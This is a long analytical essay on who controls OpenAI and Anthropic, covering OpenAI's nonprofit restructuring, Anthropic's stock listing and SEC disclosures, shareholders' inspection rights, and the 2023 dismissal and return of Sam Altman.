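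Nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill takes a position between the two. She told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have distributed grants. But she said that with so many directors serving on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Even a director who cared only about curing diseases might hesitate to halt a release, because the Foundation itself depends on OpenAI's share price. If a halt lowered the price by 5%, a $200 billion stake would lose $10 billion. The Foundation announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal about ten years of grants at that rate. Anthropic's trustees do not face this problem, since the Trust's stock has no economic rights. The rule against considering stockholders' interests is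 meant to remove this pressure at OpenAI, but directors will still know what a halt would cost the Foundation.

Some critics wanted to separate the charity from the company. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit, and cited the conversion of Blue Cross of California as a precedent. An independent charity could have sold its shares and spent the money regardless of how the company was doing. But if it had received only money or ordinary stock, nobody with a duty to the mission would have appointed OpenAI's directors. The proposal would therefore have done more to protect the charity's wealth than to keep the technology under control.

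Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony has since weakened that claim, at least for model releases. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the final restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

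The Foundation's directors can stop a release or replace the company's board without investors' approval. These powers are greater than most critics expected when OpenAI first proposed to restructure. Whether the directors would use them against Altman depends on the nine people who serve on both boards. Moving two or three more of those people to the Foundation's board alone would make its control much more credible, and OpenAI would lose little if they stayed on the company's board as observers.

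### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued to remove Altman from its leadership and undo its conversion to a for-profit business. He had a commercial interest in the result because he controls xAI, a rival developer. O'Brien reported that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late.

The dismissal left the Foundation's control and Altman's position unchanged. The case failed on timing, so the dismissal did not resolve whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and investors cannot take it as a court's approval of the structure. It also did not limit what the attorneys general can do. California's memorandum, by its terms, does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation, and the attorney general agreed not to object only on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate. If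 that information proved false, the state could reopen the matter.

The trial left the public better informed because OpenAI's directors testified under oath. Without the trial, outsiders would not know that the safety committee had ever formally asked for a delay.

### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI president Greg Brockman said on 8 December 2026 that the company would most likely go public in 2027 (Lichtenberg, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*, 2026). OpenAI appears to have been preparing its board for this. Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026) linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible 2027 listing. When OpenAI filed its confidential draft in June, it said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

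A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control. If the Class N rights stay as they are, people who buy OpenAI's shares will have no say in appointing directors. Anthropic's public shareholders can at least vote on three board seats, although the founders can outvote them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

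OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, as Anthropic does. But its agreement with California requires most of its directors to be independent, along with every member of its audit, pay and nominating committees, so putting a founder on the nominating committee would break the agreement.

OpenAI has not announced any special voting rights for its founders. Altman is the only founder on either board, and he has one vote among eleven at the Foundation and one among nine at the Group. OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's written approval to give him or Brockman a special share that voted on directors. The memorandum makes some exceptions for Class B, an existing class, including shares issued to buy another company. If the new share ended the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, the attorneys general would also be entitled to 21 days' notice.

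A founders' share that voted only on other matters might not need the Foundation's approval. Like Anthropic's Class F, it could carry a majority of the votes on stock plans and shareholders' proposals. OpenAI's founders would still have less power than Anthropic's, because they could not use the share to elect directors and the Foundation would have to approve any sale of the company. Investors will be able to check for such a share once OpenAI makes its registration statement public, which it must do at least 15 days before it begins marketing the offering.

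## What can an investor learn from public filings, and what stays hidden?

When Anthropic listed its shares, it had to publish most of the rules that determine who controls it. Securities law requires much less disclosure about how the people in control use their power. A shareholder can now find out how each director gets a seat, but usually not whether any director has ever voted against the chief executive.

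### What a listed company must disclose

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not judge whether a company's governance is good. The cover of Anthropic's October filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. But SEC staff read drafts and ask for missing information, and a company cannot sell shares until its registration statement takes effect.

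Regulation S-K is the SEC's list of what companies must tell investors. These items bear most directly on control:

| Item | What the company must disclose | What investors can learn about control |
|---|---|---|
| 105, risk factors | The main reasons an investment might go badly | Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote |
| 202, share rights | Each class's votes and other rights, and provisions that could delay a takeover | How the five classes divide power, and when the staggered board begins |
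| 401, directors | Each director's background, and any arrangement with someone else that led to their selection | Which directors the Trust elected |
| 403, large holders | Holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and the stakes of directors and top executives | Who holds the single Class F and Class T shares |
| 404, related parties | Dealings above $120,000 with directors, executives, their close relatives or large voting holders | Conflicts of interest that could sway a director |
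| 407, governance | Which directors are independent, who sits on each committee, and how the board finds candidates | Whether the company uses the controlled-company exemption |
| 601, exhibits | The charter, the bylaws and important contracts | The detailed terms that the prospectus only summarizes |

Most of these items also apply to a company's annual report or its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote. Anthropic's first annual report and proxy statement should appear in 2027. Similar rules cover executive pay. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan.

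A registration statement is better evidence than a company's blog post, because investors who bought the shares can sue over a materially misleading statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The risk of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every conceivable risk. Mowshowitz called such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate, and thought Anthropic had used its filing to play down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. The filing is therefore a better guide to Anthropic's voting rules than to its priorities.

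Regulation S-K may come to require less disclosure. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he wanted to cut immaterial disclosure from it and invited comments. Investors who rely on a particular item may want to check its current wording.

### How Anthropic's terms came into view

Before the October filing, outsiders had only partial records. Anyone can order a Delaware company's charter from the state for a fee. Willison (2026) found Anthropic charters that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. The 2021 version committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

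But a charter often depends on contracts that the state doesn't hold. According to loops, Anthropic's September 2026 charter defined even "Founders" by reference to an unpublished voting agreement. An earlier charter required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve certain decisions, but only an undisclosed contract listed those decisions.

Anthropic's announcements were also incomplete. When Chris Liddell joined the board in February, the company did not say who had elected him, so loops worked it out by elimination. Before the listing, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston looked into whether the Trust really elected a majority of the board and answered "Kinda," based on an announcement Anthropic had made in April.

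On 22 October, four days before the public filing, a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz carried in German described the Trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. By then Anthropic's executives had already met public-market investors to promote its fast-growing revenue. SEC rules let a company gauge interest from large institutions before it files publicly. Fund managers could therefore question the executives before small investors had an official document to read.

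The SEC had been reviewing a draft for months before the public filing on 26 October. Anthropic submitted the draft confidentially on 1 June, according to Fortune (2026), and in late September Reuters saw a version that described the Founder LLC. Ordinary investors had 24 days between the public filing and the start of trading to read a prospectus of more than 330 pages and its 33 exhibits.

A company that uses confidential review must later publish its earlier drafts, so investors can compare them to see when the founders' controlling vote first appeared. The SEC also releases its staff's letters and the company's replies, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters could show whether the staff pressed Anthropic to explain the Trust more clearly.

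### Did Anthropic file the agreements in full?

Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, according to Rijo. The filing also includes an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote charities' shares. These documents address most of the Journal's complaint.

No exhibit on Rijo's list is called a voting agreement, which is the contract that loops thought might restrict the Trust's choice of directors. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the companies go public, so this one may have lapsed. The stockholders' agreement may also have replaced part of it, so an investor who wants to know should start with that agreement.

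The trust and founder agreements are probably complete in every way that matters to investors. The redactions Rijo describes are in the commercial contracts, and the SEC's rule lets a company black out a term only if it is immaterial and the company treats it as private. The vote required to override the Trust is almost certainly material to someone buying a share. But companies may also leave out immaterial schedules. A careful reader would search both agreements for three asterisks in brackets, which Anthropic used to mark deleted text, and for references to missing attachments.

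The exhibits contain details that are easy to miss in the prospectus. For example, employees lose their Class E votes if they go to work for a competitor, so a researcher who left for a rival over a safety dispute would lose those votes.

Commercial redactions can also hide information relevant to control. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argued that investors now know who can pause a model's release and should test whether that authority survives a missed revenue target. The revenue targets behind some of Google's funding would help with this test, but Anthropic redacted them. Shareholders know that a shortfall could affect Google's payments, but not how close Anthropic is to one, so they can't tell when its directors are under the most pressure to approve a release.

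Later amendments may be harder to follow. Anthropic must publish any change to its charter, but SEC rules are less clear about changes to documents in the 99 series, which covers exhibits that fit no other category. If stockholders weakened the Trust in a way that materially affected Class A holders' rights, Anthropic would have to disclose it. It might not have to publish a smaller change, such as a shorter notice period for trustees.

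Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, handled this better by publishing a set of amendments to its trust agreement with a clean copy of the whole text (Oversight Board, 2023). One amendment concerns the platforms' commitment to follow the board's decisions on individual posts, and another only updates Facebook's corporate name to Meta. Readers could see every change and judge which ones mattered. Anthropic has a stronger reason to do the same because its trust, unlike the Oversight Board's, has some control over the company's board of directors.

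### What Anthropic must report from now on

A listed company must report certain events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. These include the arrival or departure of a director, a change of control, and any charter amendment that the company has not already disclosed in a proxy statement. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director writes about it.

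Anthropic was still private when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, so these rules didn't apply and outsiders could only guess at the reason. If a director resigned now and Anthropic reported no disagreement, shareholders would have fairly good evidence that there wasn't a serious one, though they still might not learn why the director left.

Trustees are not directors of Anthropic, so the rule about resignations does not cover them. Anthropic (2026) voluntarily announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment as a trustee on its website in January. The Trust has no general duty to make its own public filings, as loops noted. If a trustee resigned because Anthropic had withheld test results, shareholders might learn about it only if the trustee or the company chose to tell them. The sudden loss of every trustee would probably be important enough to require a report, but a single resignation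 in protest might not be, even though it could be the clearest warning outsiders get.

Directors and senior executives must report sales and gifts of their shares within two business days, so shareholders will be able to see how quickly Dario and Daniela Amodei make the gifts they have pledged. Co-founders who are neither directors nor senior executives generally don't have to file these reports.

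### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq ordinarily requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent of management, and independent directors to oversee executive pay and the nomination of new directors. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from these requirements. The reasoning is that a majority holder can choose the board anyway, so an independent nominating committee would be a formality.

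A controlled company using the exemption must still have an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts and auditors, although a newly listed company gets up to a year to complete the committee. Its independent directors must meet regularly without management, and the company must tell investors that it is using the exemption.

The reasoning behind the exemption suits a family business better than Anthropic. In a family business, the relatives who sit on the nominating committee usually own the controlling shares. At Anthropic, the Trust holds the controlling votes, but KSL reported that the committee seat went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The ordinary rule would bar any executive from the committee.

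Anthropic could keep the exemption for decades. If the founders' Class F share ended, the Trust would still elect most of the directors. If the Trust instead lost its power and the whole board came up for a general vote, the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes.

Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee has little effect on who fills the three board seats chosen in the general vote, because the founders can elect whomever they like. It could matter more for the choice of trustees. According to Zinner, who relied on the final prospectus, existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote but must give the committee advance notice. Amodei, an executive the trustees are meant to oversee at arm's length, therefore knows about a candidate before the appointment takes effect.

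This notice could be useful if the committee knew of a conflict of interest that the trustees had missed, and it does not give the committee a veto. But it also gives an executive time to argue against a candidate who might be difficult. Trustees serve one-year terms that their colleagues can renew indefinitely, so the company could make such arguments every year. Shareholders will see only the final list of trustees.

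### What shareholders can ask to inspect

Delaware lets any shareholder, even one with a single share, inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The $2 million minimum holding for suits over the balancing duty does not apply to these requests. An investor who suspected that Anthropic's directors had ignored a safety warning could request documents before deciding whether to find other shareholders to join a suit.

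In March 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Before then, judges decided which records each shareholder needed, and these sometimes included emails. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for an investor in Palantir, the data analytics company, who wanted emails about changes to an investors' rights agreement. Palantir had handled the matter informally, so its official records of it were incomplete.

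The 2025 law instead lists the records that shareholders can ordinarily see, including the charter and bylaws, board and committee minutes, the materials directors received for their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The shareholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get anything else, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the documents are necessary and essential. Companies had complained that inspections had become expensive searches through executives' email, and some had left Delaware or threatened to.

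To guard against boards that avoid keeping records, the law lets a judge order a company without minutes to produce the closest equivalent. The list of records open to inspection also includes some contracts in which a company gives its stockholders governance rights. If Anthropic's old voting agreement was one of these and remains in force, a stockholder with a proper purpose could ask to see it.

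An Anthropic shareholder might suspect that management had pressed the Trust's directors into approving a dangerous model. Minutes and board papers would show what test results the directors received and probably how they voted, but not a message that a founder sent to a director the night before the vote. To get the documents, the shareholder would need some credible evidence of wrongdoing, which is hard to find without a source inside the company. Anthropic could then insist on confidentiality, so other shareholders might never learn what the documents contained.

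The right to inspect also covers only the company's records. Anthropic's files may include letters from the trustees, but the trustees' own minutes and notes belong to the Trust. If the trustees considered removing a director and decided against it, an inspection might find no record of the discussion.

### Ten questions about Anthropic

The table applies these rules to the questions a shareholder might reasonably ask about control.

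| Question | Can a shareholder find out? | Where to look | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects each director? | Yes | Prospectus, then yearly proxy statements | Any informal influence on the choice |
| Who picks the trustees? | Yes | Prospectus and trust agreement | Why the trustees chose or rejected a candidate |
| Who can overrule the trustees? | Yes, with effort | Trust agreement and charter | Whether anyone has threatened to do it |
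| How do founders vote inside the Founder LLC? | The rule, but not the votes | Prospectus and founder agreement | How each founder voted |
| When do employees' Class E votes count? | Yes, with effort | Charter and prospectus | How much influence managers have over those votes |
| Whose shares can Dario Amodei vote besides his own? | Mostly | Ownership table and the two charity proxies | Informal understandings with other holders |
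| What are trustees told? | Partly | Charter and trust agreement | What they have asked for, and what Anthropic has refused |
| Why did a director leave? | Partly | Form 8-K | Most reasons other than a disagreement |
| Why did a trustee leave? | Only if someone explains | Announcements and interviews | Anything the trustee and company keep private |
| Have directors ever blocked management? | Generally no | Board minutes, through an inspection or lawsuit | Nearly all of it |

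Public filings describe the rules well but show little about what people did. Outsiders could not answer several questions about the rules before October 2026, so the listing made a real difference. Some details still take work to find. For example, it is easy to overlook that one of the Trust's four board seats requires an extra approval.

Shareholders could learn a little about the Founder LLC from the vote counts that Anthropic, as a listed company, must publish within four business days of a shareholder meeting. If Anthropic reported the Class F votes separately, and they split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, the founders had probably failed to agree on a position. If it reported only totals, readers usually couldn't tell whether this had happened. The founders don't have to explain how they decided to cast their votes.

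The most important gap among the formal terms is trustees' access to information. Morley and colleagues described the trustees' right to request information as part of a separate agreement with the company. Rijo's list includes no exhibit by that name, although Anthropic may have put the agreement's terms in the trust agreement. Even if shareholders can read those terms in full, they won't know whether trustees have used the right. With the same formal rights, a trustee who asks for raw test results every month will understand the company much better than one who waits for a quarterly presentation.

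Public documents contain only indirect evidence about whether directors have stopped management from doing something. A proxy statement must give the number of board meetings and name any director who missed more than a quarter of their required meetings. Frequent meetings and good attendance suggest that directors are paying attention, but they don't show whether anyone disagreed. Anthropic does not have to publish how directors voted or which proposals management withdrew after directors objected.

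### What outsiders can learn about OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its agreement with California's attorney general contains some of the same information, including who appoints the company's directors and which decisions need the Foundation's approval. The Foundation's board chooses its own members. Until October, nobody outside Anthropic could read its trust agreement, and in some respects OpenAI's terms are better documented than Anthropic's were then.

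OpenAI's business is a Delaware corporation, so anyone can order its charter from the state. The charter might show whether other stockholders can remove its directors, unless it refers to a private contract, as Anthropic's did.

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives its safety committee power over releases, and outsiders have only rough, dated figures for its largest shareholders. The company does not have to report a director's resignation on Form 8-K or publish its dealings with its executives' other companies. The OpenAI Foundation must file a public annual tax return that lists its directors and certain transactions with insiders. These returns can appear almost a year after the period they cover, and they contain much less about the business than a prospectus would.

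OpenAI's terms could also change before a listing. Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement with the company if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of some changes, but it does not have to tell the public at the same time. Investors should therefore rely on the eventual prospectus and its exhibits rather than the terms announced in 2025.

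Zico Kolter testified in court about the safety committee's two formal requests for a delay. Even a prospectus might never have disclosed what he said. Shareholders have no comparable testimony about Anthropic's directors, although Anthropic has published far more documents.

### Is full disclosure of weak rights enough?

Many supporters of founder control think investors need only an honest account of what they are buying. If a share in Lantern Robotics would be worth $50 with a useful vote, and investors expect the founder's control to cost them $4 a share in bad decisions, they will offer $46. The founder pays for the extra power by raising less money. Investors who dislike the terms can buy something else. On this view, a regulator that banned shares with weak voting rights would block a deal that both sides understood.

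Anthropic's offering fits this argument, because the company warned buyers how little their votes would count and still raised a record sum. Such terms have become common. In 2025, 41% of US public offerings had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data cited by Lichtenberg. Big investors have opposed these arrangements for years, but many keep buying the shares.

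The argument is weaker where the price depends on conduct that investors can't see. To estimate the cost of control at Anthropic, they need to know who can stop a release and have some idea of how likely those people are to do it. An investor who thinks the directors will often hold back profitable models should pay less than one who thinks they never will, but both find the same voting rules in the prospectus. They can guess, but a price based on guesses doesn't show that they have understood the risk.

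Investors with few votes also have few ways to respond to bad news. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the market asking shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars. If these investors learned in 2028 that the directors had ignored a serious warning, they could sue, or sell at a price that had probably already fallen, but they could not replace the board.

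Some people bear the risk without having agreed to the terms. Workers whose pensions hold index funds may own Anthropic shares they didn't choose. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) discusses how an AI downturn could also hurt people who own no AI stock. A lower share price compensates buyers for weak shareholder rights, but not people who lose their jobs when a large AI company fails.

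Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, which can differ from what matters to the public. An accident that cost Anthropic $100 million could be a catastrophe for the people it injured and still have little effect on the shares, because the loss would be less than a hundredth of 1% of the company's reported $1.5 trillion valuation. Anthropic might have to report such an accident if it exposed a wider problem, but not merely because of the harm to the victims.

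A company could reveal a good deal about its directors' conduct without publishing board minutes or reports of a model's weaknesses. There is good reason to withhold both, because directors would speak less frankly if they expected the public to read their minutes, and the reports could help attackers. Anthropic could report every trustee's departure within four business days and let the trustee explain it. It could also disclose how many information requests from trustees it had refused, and how many releases its directors had delayed, after enough time had passed to protect confidential plans. Kolter gave a figure of this kind in court without naming any model.

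## Why can a board with the legal power to decide still lose?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later, although nobody outside the board had a vote on either decision. A board can lose real authority because it knows too little to make its own choices, or because the people who must carry out its choices refuse. Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model explains the first cause well, and one of its simplifications helps show why refusal is so powerful.

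### When a board follows the chief executive

Aghion and Tirole describe a principal, such as a board, with the legal right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a chief executive, who recommends one. At first, neither can tell the projects apart, and some are bad enough that neither would pick one at random. Each then investigates and learns either everything about the options or nothing.

Suppose the board has a 30% chance of learning enough to decide for itself, the chief executive has a 90% chance, and the two chances are independent. In 30% of decisions, the board chooses the option it prefers. In another 63% (0.7 × 0.9), only the chief executive knows enough and proposes an option, which the board accepts. In the remaining 7% (0.7 × 0.1), neither knows enough and nothing happens.

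The board's legal right to decide changes the result even less often than you would expect from these figures. If only the board knows enough, the chief executive would take its advice even if the board had no such right. The right matters only when both know enough, which happens in 27% of decisions (0.3 × 0.9), and then only if they disagree.

A board can accept this many proposals without being negligent. If its own favorite project is worth 100 to it and the chief executive's favorite is worth 80, it gets 80.4 on average, before subtracting the cost of its own research, compared with 30 if it rejected every proposal it had not checked.

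This result assumes that the board prefers the chief executive's informed proposal to doing nothing. That could be false at an AI developer, because releasing a dangerous model might be much worse than releasing none. Aghion and Tirole note that even an uninformed board in this position can use its authority by withholding approval until the chief executive produces evidence that rules out the harmful option, if the board can verify that evidence.

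The chief executive may not want the board to know more. In the model, background information that helps the board investigate also makes it more likely to overrule him. If he has a 90% chance of being informed, he gains from sharing such information only if the board's favorite project would give him more than 90% of the benefit he would get from his own.

The chief executive also has no reason to quit in the basic model, because every project the board would choose leaves him at least as well off as having no project. Aghion and Tirole say that quitting becomes relevant if the board's choice could seriously hurt him. They also consider a board that can reverse a decision only at a cost, and so reverses it only when the benefit is larger. Lantern Robotics' directors might think a new chief executive would add $10 million to the company's value. They would then make the change if it cost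 $4 million, but not if the engineers could impose a $50 million loss by leaving. OpenAI's directors acted before they knew how large that cost would be.

### How four directors decided to dismiss Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), but neither Microsoft nor any other investor elected a director.

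In a 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman did not tell them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said he could always explain a single incident, but that four directors eventually could no longer believe him. The board in Aghion and Tirole's model can accept proposals it has not checked because it expects to benefit from them, but a board that distrusts its main source of information cannot expect that.

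Altman disputes this. He testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit, that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that there had been misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. One or more of the independent directors, probably D'Angelo, then asked him for evidence. In a 52-page memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

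Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Toner said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers, for much the same reason. Secrecy stopped Altman from blocking the vote, but it made their evidence hard to test. Sutskever admitted that it hadn't occurred to him to check Murati's accounts with several of the people they concerned.

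### From the dismissal to the return

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They also removed Brockman from the board. In their announcement the next day, they said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company that afternoon.

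Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of Altman's firing. He testified that he could not get clear reasons from the directors and called their handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. The American Bazaar reported from his testimony that Microsoft had, within 24 hours, done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues.

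The directors looked for another way to keep OpenAI going. That weekend they held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever recalled that he opposed the idea but his colleagues were much more receptive. He said the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first.

Sutskever testified that when OpenAI's executives told the board the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. A charity set up to benefit humanity might have to sacrifice its business in extreme circumstances. But the directors had not told employees what those circumstances were, and the staff soon cited her remark in their letter as a charge against the board.

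By Sunday, 19 November, Murati was supporting Altman, and text messages between them refer to her having rehired him. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, and said they stood by their decision. Shear later threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On the same day, Microsoft publicly committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them.

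On Monday, employees began circulating their letter, in which they said they might resign and join Microsoft unless every director stepped down and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, after publicly regretting his part in the dismissal, so only three directors were still holding out. Investors were considering legal action, and rivals were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers. A person close to the talks told reporters that the three directors were still prepared to find out whether employees would really quit.

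They settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Nadella had discussed possible directors by text. Toner pointed out that staff had expected either the company's destruction or Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing, and that neither happened.

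### Why the directors could not hold out

OpenAI's board could dismiss an executive, but it could not order anyone to keep working. The company could have replaced ten researchers who resigned in protest. If everyone who signed the letter had left, however, the directors would have had full legal control of a company with 23 employees, while its customers were already approaching competitors.

It is less clear how many employees would have left. The letter said they "may choose to resign", and signing it was a much smaller commitment than resigning. Toner believed that some signed out of fear, because they had seen Altman retaliate against critics and expected him to win. Support for him was therefore probably weaker than the signatures suggested, but the directors could not have found out how much weaker without risking the company.

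Microsoft made the threat to quit much more believable by promising to hire everyone. People who quit together normally have to find jobs separately, and the most sought-after can do far better than the rest. Nadella testified that hiring the team could have cost Microsoft nearly $25 billion, but losing it could also have been expensive. He wanted "to hang on to the band" and to stop its members from starting another company or joining Google or xAI. He said at the time that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

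Employees also stood to lose money. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, from employees and other holders at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If OpenAI's 770 employees had been the only sellers, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each from a $1 billion sale. By the Saturday after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price, The Information reported. When Altman returned, the deal was set to go ahead again, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

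Money does not explain everyone's conduct. Heath (2026) reports in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, and he testified that he was not worried about losing them. Toner said that many employees loved their team, cared about their work, or did not want to lose their jobs. A board that threatened any of these would have faced resistance even without a share sale.

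The directors made this worse by failing to explain themselves. Employees said in their letter that they had repeatedly asked for specific facts and that the board had "never provided any evidence", according to Newsio's *Majority of OpenAI employees threaten to quit and join Microsoft* (2023). The directors may have wanted to protect their sources or avoid a lawsuit. But *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, a commentary on Toner's interview, argued that they had weeks to prepare clear statements and could have asked the complaining executives to speak on the record, neither of which they did.

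Murati could have helped the directors most, because employees trusted her and she had supplied much of the evidence. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to legitimize the decision before she would serve as interim chief executive, but "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati has said that her concerns were entirely about management. The directors had made her central to their plan without making sure she would defend it, which was probably the board's most avoidable weakness.

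### Did the pressure correct a mistake?

Many of Altman's supporters would say instead that inexperienced directors made a reckless decision on little evidence, and that people who knew the company better stopped them from destroying it.

The outside review gives this view some support. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders, or letting Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilize the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had also badly misjudged the employees he worked with every day, expecting them not to "feel strongly either way".

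But WilmerHale's review did not clear Altman of the directors' accusations. It found that their public statement accurately described their reasons and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means the board was free to keep him, but not that it was wrong to dismiss him. According to the Daily Journal, Taylor said the review had also concluded that the directors acted in good faith.

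OpenAI did not release the full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. The firm worked for a committee of directors who had joined the board as part of the settlement. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but the new board would still have found it awkward to conclude that Altman should not have returned.

Sutskever's change of sides is also weak evidence that the accusations were false. He testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. He still described Altman's earlier conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

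The employees' pressure was a reasonable response to a board that would not explain itself. Most employees had not seen any evidence, so their pressure was not a judgment on it, and WilmerHale began its review more than two weeks after Altman's return. Even if Sutskever's memo had been entirely accurate, the letter would probably have gathered nearly as many signatures if the directors had still kept the memo secret. The episode therefore shows that employees could defeat a badly prepared board, but nobody knows whether better preparation would have changed the outcome.

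The dismissal is also a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not prompted it. That is compatible with Toner's complaint about inaccurate information on safety processes, which was about honesty rather than a particular product. Researchers who rebelled over an unexplained dismissal might have reacted differently if the directors had shown them alarming test results.

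### What has changed at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the conditions from 2023 still exist at both companies, while others have weakened or changed.

| Condition | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI, December 2026 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees can leave together | 747 of 770 threatened to | Yes, though a much larger staff is harder to organize | Yes, and employees also have some votes |
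| Another company will hire them | Microsoft promised jobs for all | No public offer | No public offer |
| Employees have money at stake | A share sale was about to close | A stock market listing is likely in 2027 | Their shares have a public market price |
| The board can explain itself | It gave no examples and had no reliable successor | More experienced directors and an anonymous hotline, so far untested | Experienced directors and stricter disclosure rules, so far untested |

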